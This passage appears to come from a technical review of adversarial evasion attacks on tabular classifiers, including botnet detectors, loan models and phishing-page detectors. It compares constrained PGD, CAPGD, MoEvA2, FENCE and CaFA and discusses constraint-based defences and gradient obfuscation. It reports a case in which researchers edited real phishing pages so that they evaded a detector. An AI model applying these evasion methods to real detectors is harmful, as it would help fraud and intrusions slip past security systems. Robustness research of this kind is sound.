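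Many relations probably have no slack at the start. If a port carried no traffic in that minute, its features are presumably all zero, so the smallest, largest and total byte counts are equal, and the total is exactly at the limit for zero packets. Raising one of these features without the others immediately breaks a rule. PGD moves nearly all of the 432 changeable features in its first step, and as on the loans, only the loss sets the direction of that step.

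Attacks that change fewer features break fewer relations, even if they ignore the relations. In 2021, the older attack on random forests had a constraint rate of 79.36% on the botnet data, but its joint rate was 0, so it may have barely altered many of the valid records.

Chernikova and Oprea's attack, FENCE, provides better evidence. It uses gradients but has no penalties for broken relations. In each round it finds the changeable feature with the largest gradient, adds a fixed number of connections on that feature's port, and sets the number of packets from the gradient. It then adjusts the bytes and the duration to fit the packets, and updates the smallest and largest values. If the record is too far from the original, FENCE halves the change and tries again. The record satisfies the rules after every round.

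FENCE fooled the neural network on 99% of the botnet records at a distance of 16. On average it changed at most three ports, and only one at distances above 12. In one case, 12 extra connections on port 443, with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, were enough to fool the network.

These distances can't be compared with the budgets of Simonetto and colleagues, because the feature scales and the network are different. But the result shows that gradients can lead to valid botnet records if the attack changes related features together. If each port has about twenty relations, changing one port can break only those twenty instead of all 360. With a 99% chance of each holding, all twenty would hold 82% of the time.

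### Five networks in 2024

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues repeated the test on the five network designs from the phishing and loan experiments. They also ran BF*, a graph search that divides each numerical feature into 150 bins and ignores relations between features. The settings were again a budget of 0.5 and 100 generations for MoEvA2. The last column shows CAA with a search of 1,000 generations. All figures are percentage accuracy.

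| Network | No attack | Constrained PGD | CAPGD | BF* | MoEvA2 | CAA, long search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both gradient attacks, constrained PGD and CAPGD, failed on every record of every network. Constrained PGD may have failed because of its short steps, as on the phishing links, but that does not explain CAPGD's failure, because CAPGD can cross the whole budget. CAPGD also failed on every record when any one of its parts was removed.

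The TabNet results are the clearest evidence against the penalty method. BF* ignores all 360 relations, yet it found valid, misclassified records for 86% of the botnet records that TabNet recognised. CAPGD accounts for every relation and found none. Valid adversarial examples are evidently common near these records, and an attack can reach them without handling the relations if its changes happen not to break any.

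With a budget of 0.25, CAA lowered accuracy to 0.0% on TabNet and 56.1% on VIME. Many valid adversarial examples therefore lie well within CAPGD's perturbation budget, so the small budget does not explain CAPGD's results.

More gradient steps did not help either. When Simonetto and colleagues varied CAPGD from 5 to 100 iterations within CAA, all five accuracies stayed the same. This is uninformative for TabNet, because the search had already brought its accuracy to zero. For TabTransformer and STG, it means CAPGD found nothing even with 100 iterations.

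The range of the byte features may explain why. Even in 100 iterations, CAPGD's step size can fall only to about 0.008. If a byte feature has a range of 2.1 billion, a step of 0.008 along that feature alone is about 16 million bytes. The median connection in Chernikova and Oprea's training data sent 415 bytes. Steps this large cannot settle inside a narrow valid region, regardless of the direction the penalties give.

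The penalties may not be why gradient attacks fail on TabTransformer and STG, since even the long search found almost no valid adversarial examples on TabTransformer and none on STG. With a budget of 5 and the normal search, TabTransformer's accuracy fell to 86.5%, while STG's stayed at 95.3%. There may be no valid adversarial examples for STG within these budgets. A failed search doesn't prove this, though, because the search lowered RLN's accuracy only slightly in 100 generations but to 24.1% in 200.

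### Networks trained to resist attacks

*TabularBench* adds results for the same designs after adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked records as well as ordinary ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on botnet records.

| Network | Under CAA, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Under CAA, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
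| RLN | 94.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| VIME | 40.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

VIME improves by 53 points with adversarial training. TabNet stops recognising botnets because its training failed, so its result can't be used to judge the attacks. All the successes in the CAA columns must come from the search, because CAPGD found none on the undefended networks and adversarial training is unlikely to make CAPGD's task easier. The search ran for only 100 generations, too few to expose the undefended RLN, so VIME's 94.0% may also be too optimistic. The 2021 experiment used 1,000 generations and is stronger evidence for adversarial training. After Simonetto and colleagues retrained their network on MoEvA2's examples, the search's joint rate fell from 100% to 0.8%.

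*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives no comparable figure for the newest type of tabular model. It tests TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify a new record by comparing it with example rows. Both accept at most 500 features, so they can't be tested on the botnet data, which has 756.

### Relations and features

On the intensive-care data, which has 30 relations, CAPGD beat the search attack MoEvA2 on all five networks. On TabTransformer, for example, CAPGD lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 48.0%, while MoEvA2 lowered it to 59.2%. Penalties thus beat the search with 30 linear relations but found no adversarial examples with 360. The datasets also differ in their number of features and in how widely the values spread, so these results do not isolate the effect of the number of relations.

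TabularBench's malware data has only seven relations, the fewest in the benchmark, but is the hardest to attack. CAA lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on any of the five networks, even without adversarial training. The data has 24,222 features, and most of them appear in each relation. Many are yes-or-no features, such as whether a program imports a particular function. As with the loan term, changing even one of these exceeds the budget of 0.5, so the attack cannot change any of them. The budget may therefore protect these networks more than the relations do.

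## Credit scoring with added constraints that have no gradient

The 360 botnet relations came with the data, but in the same 2021 study Simonetto and colleagues also invented constraints and added them to the datasets as a defence. If constraints make a model hard to attack, a developer could protect it by adding more. They chose constraints that have no gradient for an attack to follow. With these added, constrained PGD's joint rate on the loan network fell from 9.85% to 0. Either fewer valid adversarial examples exist after the change, or the attack can no longer find them.

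### A column that compares two features with their means

The defence adds new columns to the table. Each new column, z, depends on two existing features, u and v, and on their means in the training set:

z = 1 if exactly one of u and v is at or above its mean, and z = 0 otherwise

This operation is an exclusive or (XOR). The developer adds the new columns to the model's inputs and retrains it. A record is valid only if z agrees with u and v, and the attacker knows this rule.

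Suppose the mean loan is $15,000, and a borrower whose income is far above the mean asks for $14,600. Only the income is above its mean, so z = 1. If the attack raises the loan to $15,400, both features are above their means and z has to become 0.

Adding a column for every pair of features would make the table enormous. Simonetto and colleagues therefore ranked the features an attacker can change by approximate Shapley value, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's output. They paired only the top features and kept the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of features. Their formula allows five top features, or ten pairs, for the 47 loan features, and 19 top features, or 171 pairs, for the 756 botnet features. (The paper's text describes five and 19 as numbers of pairs, but in the formula they are numbers of features.) The retrained models performed about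 as well as before on unaltered records.

### A penalty without a slope

The translation table turns the new constraint into a penalty equal to the absolute difference between z and its correct value. The table below shows this penalty for the example, with z still at 1.

| Loan amount | Correct z | Penalty | Slope in the loan amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,600 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $14,999 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
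| $15,000 | 0 | 1 | none, because the penalty jumps |
| $15,400 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $22,600 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is flat on both sides of the mean, so the gradient is the same at $15,400 as at $22,600, even though reducing the $15,400 loan by $401 would make it valid again.

The penalty does have a gradient with respect to z itself, which pushes z towards the correct value. But the loan budget of 0.2 is too small to flip a yes-or-no feature, so z can fall only to 0.8, which rounds back to 1.

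Constrained PGD may not have used this penalty. The new constraint is not convex, so by the published description it belongs to the repair function, which can overwrite z. The 2021 update then projects the repaired record back into the budget. If the attack has raised the loan by $800, or 0.02 on a scale with a $40,000 range, and the repair has changed z by 1, the projection shrinks both changes to a fifth. The loan ends at $14,760 and z at 0.8. This record is valid after rounding, but the projection has removed most of the attack's change. If the attack had raised the loan by $4,000, the loan would end at about $15,400 and z would round to 1, which is invalid.

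### Results

The table shows the joint rates that Simonetto and colleagues report, in per cent.

| Model | Attack | Data | Original constraints | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Constrained PGD | Loans | 9.85 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | MoEvA2 | Loans | 97.48 | 80.43 |
| Neural network | MoEvA2 | Botnet | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | MoEvA2 | Loans | 41.51 | 19.73 |
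| Random forest | MoEvA2 | Botnet | 5.41 | 6.63 |
| Random forest | MoEvA2 | Malware | 39.30 | 28.52 |
| Random forest | MoEvA2 | Phishing | 31.89 | 20.99 |

They did not rerun constrained PGD on the botnet network, where it had never succeeded.

The defence made it harder for MoEvA2 to find records that were both valid and misclassified. On the loan network, the share of loans with such a record fell by 17 points. MoEvA2 still found a valid record for every loan, and the share with a misclassified record fell much less, from 99.90% to 93.33%. For many loans, it found records of each kind but none that were both.

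Adding constraints protected the loan network about as well as adversarial retraining did. MoEvA2's joint rate was 82.00% after retraining on 94,000 of its own examples and 77.23% with both defences together.

### Robust, or only hard to attack

Image researchers have often concluded that a model was robust when the attack on it was broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. New attacks defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

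One of the defeated defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles the exclusive-or columns. It replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers about whether the value exceeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Its inventors could not reduce a network's accuracy below 50% with their own attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at half that budget.

The signs of obfuscation they also list include gradient-free attacks beating gradient attacks, and a larger budget bringing no more successes. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the first sign as strong evidence of obfuscation when gradient attacks fail and gradient-free ones succeed. The defended loan network fits this pattern, with success rates of 0% for constrained PGD and 80.43% for MoEvA2. But the undefended network already showed both signs. The gap between the two attacks was 88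 points before the defence and 80 after it, so it is better evidence about constrained PGD than about the new columns. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, also warn that such signs miss some cases and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

The fall in MoEvA2's success is the best evidence that the robustness is real. MoEvA2 searches without gradients, so a missing gradient cannot explain why its success rate fell by 17 points on the loan data and to zero on the botnet data. The same reasoning applies to the random forests, which never had gradients.

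Yet the search uses the penalties to rank its candidates, and a flat penalty is the same for a loan $1 above the mean as for one $8,000 above it. The search may also need more time. It succeeded on 84% of the loans after 12 generations against the undefended network, but on only 80.43% after 100 generations against the defended one.

Earlier studies of constraints in general give mixed evidence on whether they protect a model. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that enforcing the constraints restored a model's accuracy by 34% in one experiment. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports misclassification rates above 95% for attacks that obey the constraints, and about 50% even when the attacker controlled only five random features. Neither result carries over easily, because the constraints in those studies rule out some records. Under the exclusive-or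 constraint, every loan that was possible before is still possible and has exactly one correct value in each new column.

### New columns use up the budget

The defence could still reduce the number of adversarial examples, because changes to the new columns presumably count toward the perturbation budget. The published definition measures distance over all features, and Simonetto and colleagues otherwise kept their protocol.

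On the loan data, each of the five top features appears in four pairs. If one of them crosses its mean, four columns have to flip, which moves the record a distance of √4 = 2, ten times the budget. The pairs stay the same only if all five features cross or none do, so in practice the attack has to keep every top feature on its original side of its mean. MoEvA2 evidently did this for most loans, perhaps because a budget of 0.2 seldom takes a feature across its mean.

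The botnet budget of 4 is much larger, but each of the 19 top features appears in 18 pairs, so one crossing flips 18 columns and moves the record √18 ≈ 4.24, just over the budget. If k features cross, k(19 − k) columns flip, which is at least 18 unless all 19 cross. The attack therefore effectively can't change the 171 new columns, and a network that relies on them is hard to fool. This may be why MoEvA2 fell to zero, though with only 19 new columns some crossings would fit within the budget.

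Under this explanation, the robustness is real for the budget as defined, but the budget no longer measures what the attacker does. A borrower who asks for $800 more changes one number on the form. The bank's software computes the new columns, so their flips take no effort from the borrower. If the evaluator measured distance over the original features only, the defence would change the network but not the set of permitted loans.

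### An attack that recomputes the column

The new constraint has the form "feature equals expression", and CAPGD repairs constraints of this form after every step by overwriting the feature. The published constraint language allows only arithmetic in expressions, not comparisons, but a program can evaluate an exclusive or as easily as a sum. With that extension, the repair would set z to exactly the right value each time.

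Each flipped column still pushes the repaired record out of the budget, unless the evaluator excludes the new columns from the distance. The gradient would also still omit the loan amount's effect on the classifier through z, as it does with the instalment.

Nobody seems to have published such an attack on this defence. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) tested their combined attack only against adversarial training, citing work that found it the only reliable defence. *TabularBench* covers adversarial training and data augmentation. In his thesis, Simonetto repeats the 2021 experiment, presents it as a study of how constraints hinder attacks rather than as a defence, and concedes that adaptive attacks, those designed for a particular defence, might breach it. Other defences have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke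 thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

### Replacing the jump with a slope

An attacker might try to restore the gradient by replacing the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(u − m)))

Here u is the scaled loan amount, m is its mean and k sets the steepness. The slope of the curve is k · s · (1 − s), which is at most k/4. In the loan example, with z fixed at 1, the penalty becomes s(u).

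Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit of scaled loan amount. The attack starts at $14,600 and follows the sign of the gradient in steps of 0.02 ($800), which it later shortens. It may move up to 0.2 ($8,000) in total. The best valid loan is just under $15,000.

| Steepness k | Penalty at $14,600 (valid) | Penalty at $15,400 (invalid) | Penalty slope at both | Where the attack ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
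| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.5 | $22,600, invalid |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 19.7 | about $13,600, valid |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.05 | $22,600, invalid |

With k = 10, the penalty's slope never exceeds 2.5, so the loss gradient outweighs it everywhere and the smoothed objective has its optimum at an invalid loan. With k = 1,000, the penalty matches the real constraint almost exactly, but its slope exceeds 3 only within about $230 of the mean. An $800 step jumps over that range, and beyond it the penalty's gradient is almost zero. The middle value of k keeps the loan valid but pushes it below its starting amount, where the loss is lower than before the attack.

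Athalye and colleagues met the same difficulty. Their attack evaluates the network with the exact jump and uses a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. Using the substitute for both steps made the attack useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. For thermometer encoding, the substitute was a ramp with a slope of 1 everywhere above the threshold, so the gradient does not fade as the record moves away from the threshold.

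For the exclusive-or constraint, an attacker can get such a ramp without any approximation by writing the rule differently. With m₁ and m₂ for the two means, "and" and "or" suffice:

(z = 1 and u ≥ m₁ and v < m₂) or (z = 1 and u < m₁ and v ≥ m₂) or (z = 0 and u ≥ m₁ and v ≥ m₂) or (z = 0 and u < m₁ and v < m₂)

The same records satisfy this version, but the translation table gives it a different penalty. At $15,400 with z = 1, the smallest change that satisfies the rule is to lower the loan below its mean, so the penalty is 0.01, with a slope of 1 in the loan amount. The missing gradient therefore comes from the way the rule is written. The penalty's slope of 1 is still smaller than the loss's slope of 3, so constrained PGD, with its fixed weight of 1, would raise the loan to $22,600. With any weight above 3, the loan would end up at about $15,000.

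## Constrained PGD in other groups' experiments

Simonetto and colleagues invented constrained PGD and ran every test of it described so far. Their published accounts disagree about its step sizes and its repair, so its weakness could come partly from their program. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) ran the official code on other data, networks and constraints, as a baseline for their own attack, also called CaFA. Constrained PGD did badly again, this time because most of the records it produced were invalid. It fooled the network on almost every record, which it had mostly failed to do on the 2021 loans.

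### Five thousand mined constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues used three public datasets. The first describes phishing pages by 10 features and differs from the phishing-link dataset that Simonetto and colleagues used. The second has 11 features for predicting whether a bank's customers will buy a service. The third, Adult, has 13 features for predicting whether a person's income exceeds a threshold.

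These datasets come without a list of relations, so Ben-Tov and colleagues mined the relations from the training data as denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. A denial constraint is a set of comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once. For each constraint, they fixed one of the two records as a real training record, so the constraint limits the attacked record directly. Suppose the training record is a page with a 200-character address and 90% external links, and the constraint is that no page has both a longer address and a larger share of external links. An attacked page must then satisfy

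length ≤ 200 or share ≤ 0.9

They kept 5,000 such constraints for each dataset. The mining software allows a few exceptions to each rule, so 4.6% of the real test records for phishing, 11.7% for the bank data and 15.3% for Adult break the constraints. When Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately broke known rules in the bank records, the mined constraints detected 75.1% of the changes. "Valid" in their results therefore means consistent with the mined rules, which excludes some possible records and admits some impossible ones.

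The penalty method handles denial constraints poorly. A constraint with two comparisons is an "or", which the 2021 translation table turns into a minimum. If the program measures violations in the original units, a page with a 210-character address and 100% external links has a penalty of min(10, 0.1) = 0.1. The share of external links can exceed its limit by at most 0.1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.1, and its gradient changes the address length only when the address is less than 0.1 characters too long. The penalty is even weaker for constraints that forbid two values from being equal. It is the tiny number τ when the values are equal and drops to zero once one of them has moved by τ, a change that rounding then reverses.

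### Results with a penalty weight of 0.1

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran both plain PGD and constrained PGD for 100 iterations with a step size of 1 and let each feature change by up to 100. They set the penalty weight to 0.1 instead of the published formula's 1. The table shows percentages for a neural network with five hidden layers, averaged over three runs of 1,000 test records each. The CaFA rows are for the variant with the higher joint rates.

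| Data | Attack | Constraint rate | Misclassification rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | PGD | 0.30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Phishing pages | Constrained PGD | 3.70 | 99.36 | 3.40 |
| Phishing pages | MoEvA2 | 80.16 | 57.0 | 43.46 |
| Phishing pages | CaFA | 88.46 | 78.53 | 67.03 |
| Bank | PGD | 4.93 | 100 | 4.93 |
| Bank | Constrained PGD | 10.9 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Bank | MoEvA2 | 47.5 | 26.73 | 8.8 |
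| Bank | CaFA | 56.73 | 54.46 | 28.43 |
| Adult | PGD | 3.50 | 100 | 3.50 |
| Adult | Constrained PGD | 25.53 | 100 | 25.36 |
| Adult | MoEvA2 | 47.06 | 58.10 | 20.5 |
| Adult | CaFA | 54.03 | 72.63 | 32.5 |

The penalties raised the joint rate by a factor of 11 on the phishing pages, 2 on the bank data and 7 on Adult, with almost no drop in misclassifications. On the bank data and Adult, constrained PGD beat MoEvA2, the evolutionary search that had far outperformed it in 2021.

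The baseline for these low rates depends on which records were attacked. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the joint rate as a share of all test records, and the network misclassifies 5.3% of the phishing pages, 11.0% of the bank records and 13.9% of Adult before any attack. If their samples included these misclassified records, an attack that changed nothing could score nearly that much. Constrained PGD did no better than this on the phishing pages or the bank data. If they attacked only correctly classified records, the baseline is zero.

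Ben-Tov and colleagues write that they chose each attack's settings to maximise its joint rate, but they publish no comparison of weights. Their results suggest that 0.1 was too small. Misclassification was at or near 100%, so the attack could have given up some errors in exchange for more valid records. On the 2021 loans, where every weight was 1, the balance was reversed. A weight of 0.1 keeps a constraint in force only if the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is below 0.1. In the example above, the penalty for breaking the rule is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while the cross-entropy loss is about 0.69 at the point where the network's prediction changes.

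The sum over 5,000 constraints complicates this because, as with the botnet rules, penalties that push a feature in the same direction add up. A single multiplier can therefore be too small for a rule that stands alone and too large for a group of overlapping ones, and it also has to work for three datasets. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each constraint its own multiplier.

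A larger weight might not have fixed the attack, because its steps were very coarse. If the step of 1 is in original units, it lengthens a 112-character address by less than 1% but moves a share of links from 0 to 1. If it is in standard deviations, it is large for every feature. No weight can keep a record inside a narrow valid region with steps of that size.

The stopping rule may also have mattered. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran plain PGD with early stopping, which normally ends the attack once the network makes a mistake, and used the same parameters for constrained PGD. As with the loans, the first step depends only on the loss. If that step fools the network and the attack stops there, the penalties have no effect, whatever their weight.

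CaFA's first stage, TabPGD, shows how much the steps matter. It uses neither penalties nor the mined constraints. It caps the change to each numerical feature at a thirtieth of that feature's range, moves by a hundredth of this cap at a time, and keeps whole numbers and categories intact after every step. On its own, it had joint rates of 19.33% on the phishing pages, 9.9% on the bank data and 16.3% on Adult. Careful steps thus helped far more than 5,000 penalties on the phishing pages, about as much on the bank data, and less on Adult. Ben-Tov and colleagues do not report the obvious further test of adding the penalties to TabPGD.

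They also attacked TabNet, one of the architectures in the 2024 study. On TabNet, the CaFA variant that changes fewer features had joint rates of 44.1%, 17.6% and 43.7% on the three datasets, compared with 37.3%, 12.6% and 30.7% for MoEvA2. They give no detailed rates for constrained PGD on TabNet, so the evidence above concerns only one kind of network.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses an attack it calls surrogate-based constrained PGD, with 50 steps and momentum. It keeps features within their ranges but leaves out CAPGD's repair, and the paper states that the attack is not a faithful reproduction of CAPGD.

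### A solver after the attack

CaFA's second stage is a solver, an approach that failed in 2021. Comparing the two studies shows when a correction after the attack can work. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran their solver after plain PGD, which separates the solver's effect from the attack's. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Attack before the solver | Valid before | Valid after | Misclassified after | Joint rate after |
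|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (2021) | PGD | 0.00 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet (2021) | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Phishing pages | PGD | 0.30 | 6.5 | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| Phishing pages | TabPGD | 19.43 | 88.46 | 78.53 | 67.03 |
| Bank | PGD | 4.93 | 48.46 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| Bank | TabPGD | 10.16 | 56.73 | 54.46 | 28.43 |
| Adult | PGD | 3.50 | 21.16 | 65.06 | 8.50 |
| Adult | TabPGD | 16.7 | 54.03 | 72.63 | 32.5 |

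The two failures of 2021 have different causes. On the loan data, the solver seldom returned a valid record. Simonetto and colleagues explain that it sometimes found no solution within the budget. But a solution always exists, because the original loan is valid and lies at distance zero, so the solver must have either failed to find it, perhaps because of the power in the instalment formula, or returned records that narrowly missed the checker's tolerance. On the botnet data, the solver always returned valid records, but they never fooled the network. More PGD iterations changed neither result.

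The botnet failure follows from the solver's task of finding a valid record close to PGD's output. The earlier example, with the loss 3u − v and the rule u = v, shows this if each feature can change by at most 1. (CaFA also caps each feature's change, but at a smaller value.) PGD goes to (1, −1), where the loss is 4. The nearest valid point is (0, 0), the original record, so the solver undoes the entire attack. The best valid point is (1, 1), with a loss of 2, but it is farther from PGD's output. Reaching it means changing v by 2, while reaching (0, 0) changes each feature by only 1.

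CaFA's solver gets closer to such points because it holds most features at their attacked values. It ranks the features by how many constraints restrict them, frees the least restricted first, and uses binary search to find the smallest number it must free, up to half of all features. In the example, freeing only v gives (1, 1), the best valid record. Freeing only u gives (−1, −1), where the loss is −2, which is worse than where the attack started. The ranking ignores the classifier, so the solver preserves misclassifications only because changing few features tends to keep most of the attack's changes.

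The attack that runs before the solver matters as much as the solver. The projection made 88.46% of TabPGD's phishing pages valid but only 6.5% of plain PGD's. PGD had moved its records so far that freeing half the features within CaFA's cap was rarely enough to make them valid. PGD's valid records were also less likely to fool the network, which misclassified 35% of the valid phishing pages, 29% of the valid bank records and 40% of the valid Adult records, compared with 76%, 50% and 60% after TabPGD.

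Even CaFA loses some successful attacks by enforcing the relations last. The projection lowered TabPGD's misclassification rate by 14 to 23 points, depending on the dataset. The drop was larger, 22 to 33 points, for the CaFA variant that first freezes unimportant features one by one until it can freeze no more. This variant breaks fewer constraints before the projection, but its final joint rates were no higher: 58.5%, 27.26% and 32.4%. Perhaps its smaller changes leave the record just past the network's decision boundary, so that a small correction restores the original classification.

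The number of records a solver can make valid also depends on how strict the constraints are. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with constraints learned by an older algorithm of Leslie Valiant's, which caught only 7.9% of the deliberate errors in the bank records. The solver then made every PGD record valid, and the joint rates rose to 67.1% on the phishing pages, 26.9% on the bank data and 51.2% on Adult. A high joint rate can therefore result from a strong attack or from lax constraints.

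They also tested whether the attacked records were valid outside the table by manually editing the addresses and code of 11 real phishing pages to match them. To match one record, they made the address one character longer with one digit fewer, and added a function that emails submitted data, placing it in code that never runs. The edited page looked the same and evaded the detector. CaFA's records led to a working, undetected page in up to about 55% of cases. In this test, the solver step did not improve on the gains from changing fewer features, because the mined constraints lacked some subtle dependencies between the shares of different kinds of links.

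An attacker could also rule out invalid changes from the start. In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) take the change an ordinary attack proposes and apply as much of it as possible without breaking a constraint. They report that this outperforms an attack designed for constrained tables.

### The size of the remaining violation

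In all the rates so far, a loan whose instalment is ten cents wrong counts the same as one whose instalment is $1,000 wrong. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of the violation, which the earlier studies did not. The study is not independent, since Maxime Cordy, one of the inventors of constrained PGD, is a co-author.

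The CARDIFF attack alternates PGD steps with a correction by a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The model's denoising steps pull the altered record back towards the patterns of real ones. After each denoising step, the attack also moves the record in the direction that reduces the constraint violation fastest. Because PGD resumes after every correction, it can adjust to what the correction undid. A solver that runs only once at the end doesn't allow this.

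They tested it on lcld_v2_iid, TabularBench's version of the loan data. The violation figure is the sum of the squared violations of six relations. The last column is its square root, which better indicates the typical size of an error.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Violation | Square root of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.608 ± 0.009 | 29.931 ± 0.041 | 5.5 |
| Constrained PGD | 51.386 ± 0.010 | 14.282 ± 0.027 | 3.8 |
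| CAPGD | 30.828 ± 0.003 | 157.765 ± 0.120 | 12.6 |
| CARDIFF | 39.769 ± 0.011 | 1.841 ± 0.003 | 1.4 |

Constrained PGD halves the violation of plain PGD, which reduces the typical error by 31%. In exchange, the attack is weaker, and the network keeps 4.8 points more accuracy. One would expect this from penalties that reduce violations but are too weak to eliminate them. The constraint rate would not have shown the improvement if both attacks had left every loan invalid.

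A residual can also be misleading. If an attack produces 100 loans, each with an instalment ten cents wrong, none is valid at a tolerance of one cent, but the average squared violation is only 0.01. If a second attack produces 99 exact loans and one with an instalment $55 wrong, its constraint rate is 99%, but its average squared violation is about 30, as large as plain PGD's in the table. The second attack is far more useful, even though its residual is 3,000 times larger.

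This may explain how constrained PGD could leave a violation of 14.3 here even though at least 95% of its loans satisfied all nine relations in the 2023 preprint. If 5% of the loans accounted for the whole violation, each would have a typical error of only about 17. CAPGD's figure is harder to explain. Its repair makes the equalities hold exactly, yet its violation is five times that of PGD, which ignores constraints. An error of 100 in one loan out of 63 would be enough to produce this figure, and a ratio with a very small denominator can be wrong by that much. Alternatively, Dogoulis and colleagues may have run CAPGD without its repair. We can't tell from the average violation which explanation is right, and they don't report the share of valid loans, which could settle it.

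CARDIFF has the lowest average violation, at 1.841, but this would still allow an error of about $1.36 in every instalment if the violation is in dollars and comes entirely from the instalment equation. With a tolerance of one cent, all of those loans would be invalid. CARDIFF also needs differentiable constraints, so it could not handle the exclusive-or columns of the 2021 defence without a smooth substitute.

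The robust accuracies in the table probably count invalid loans as successful attacks. Plain PGD produced no valid loans in 2021, yet here it lowers accuracy to 46.6%. If invalid loans were counted as failed attacks, all four accuracies could rise by different amounts, which could change the ranking of the attacks.

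## An attack that adjusts its penalty weights

Constrained PGD multiplies every penalty by the same weight for every record and at every step. A weight of 1 favoured validity on the 2021 loans, and a weight of 0.1 favoured misclassification in Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests. If fixed weights cause these failures, an attack that adjusts its weights while it runs should do better.

Nishad and colleagues built such an attack in 2025, using a separate Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. On four of their five datasets, it matched or beat the evolutionary search MoEvA2. But they did not run constrained PGD or CAPGD, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from adjusting the weights.

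### Searching for one weight

Image researchers faced the same problem earlier, with one constraint instead of hundreds. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner describe an attack that minimises

distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero or less exactly when the network gives the label the attacker wants. The constant c is therefore a penalty weight on failing to fool the network. On images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the images more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works.

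*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a version of this search. It starts with c = 0.001, runs the whole attack, and multiplies c by 10 after each failure until the attack succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If 0.1 fails and 1 succeeds, for example, the next value is 0.55. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this kind with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

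They also found that no constant works for the whole run if f is based on cross-entropy. The average slope of that loss was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times steeper. A constant large enough to get the attack moving is therefore far too large by the end.

An attacker can feasibly search for one constant, but trying nine values for each of the ten loan relations, in every combination, would take about 3.5 billion runs.

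### Correcting the weight after each round

The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard tool of optimisation, estimates the weights during the run. It combines two terms for each constraint: a multiplier times the violation, and a squared penalty. In the earlier example, where the loss is 3u − v, the rule is u = v and the budget is a circle of radius 1, the method maximises

3u − v − λ(u − v) − (ρ/2)(u − v)²

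Here λ is the current estimate of the Lagrange multiplier, whose true value is 2, and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. After each round the program corrects the estimate:

λ ← λ + ρ(u − v)

If u is too large, λ rises and the next round penalises u − v more heavily; if u is too small, λ falls. In the table, λ starts at 0 and ρ stays at 1.

| Round | λ before | Best point (u, v) | Violation u − v | λ after |
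|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (0.93, 0.37) | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.56 | (0.82, 0.57) | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.82 | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.11 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.92 | (0.73, 0.68) | 0.04 | 1.97 |

The first round ends at (1, 0), the same invalid point that constrained PGD reaches with its weight of 1. Each later round cuts the violation by about half or more.

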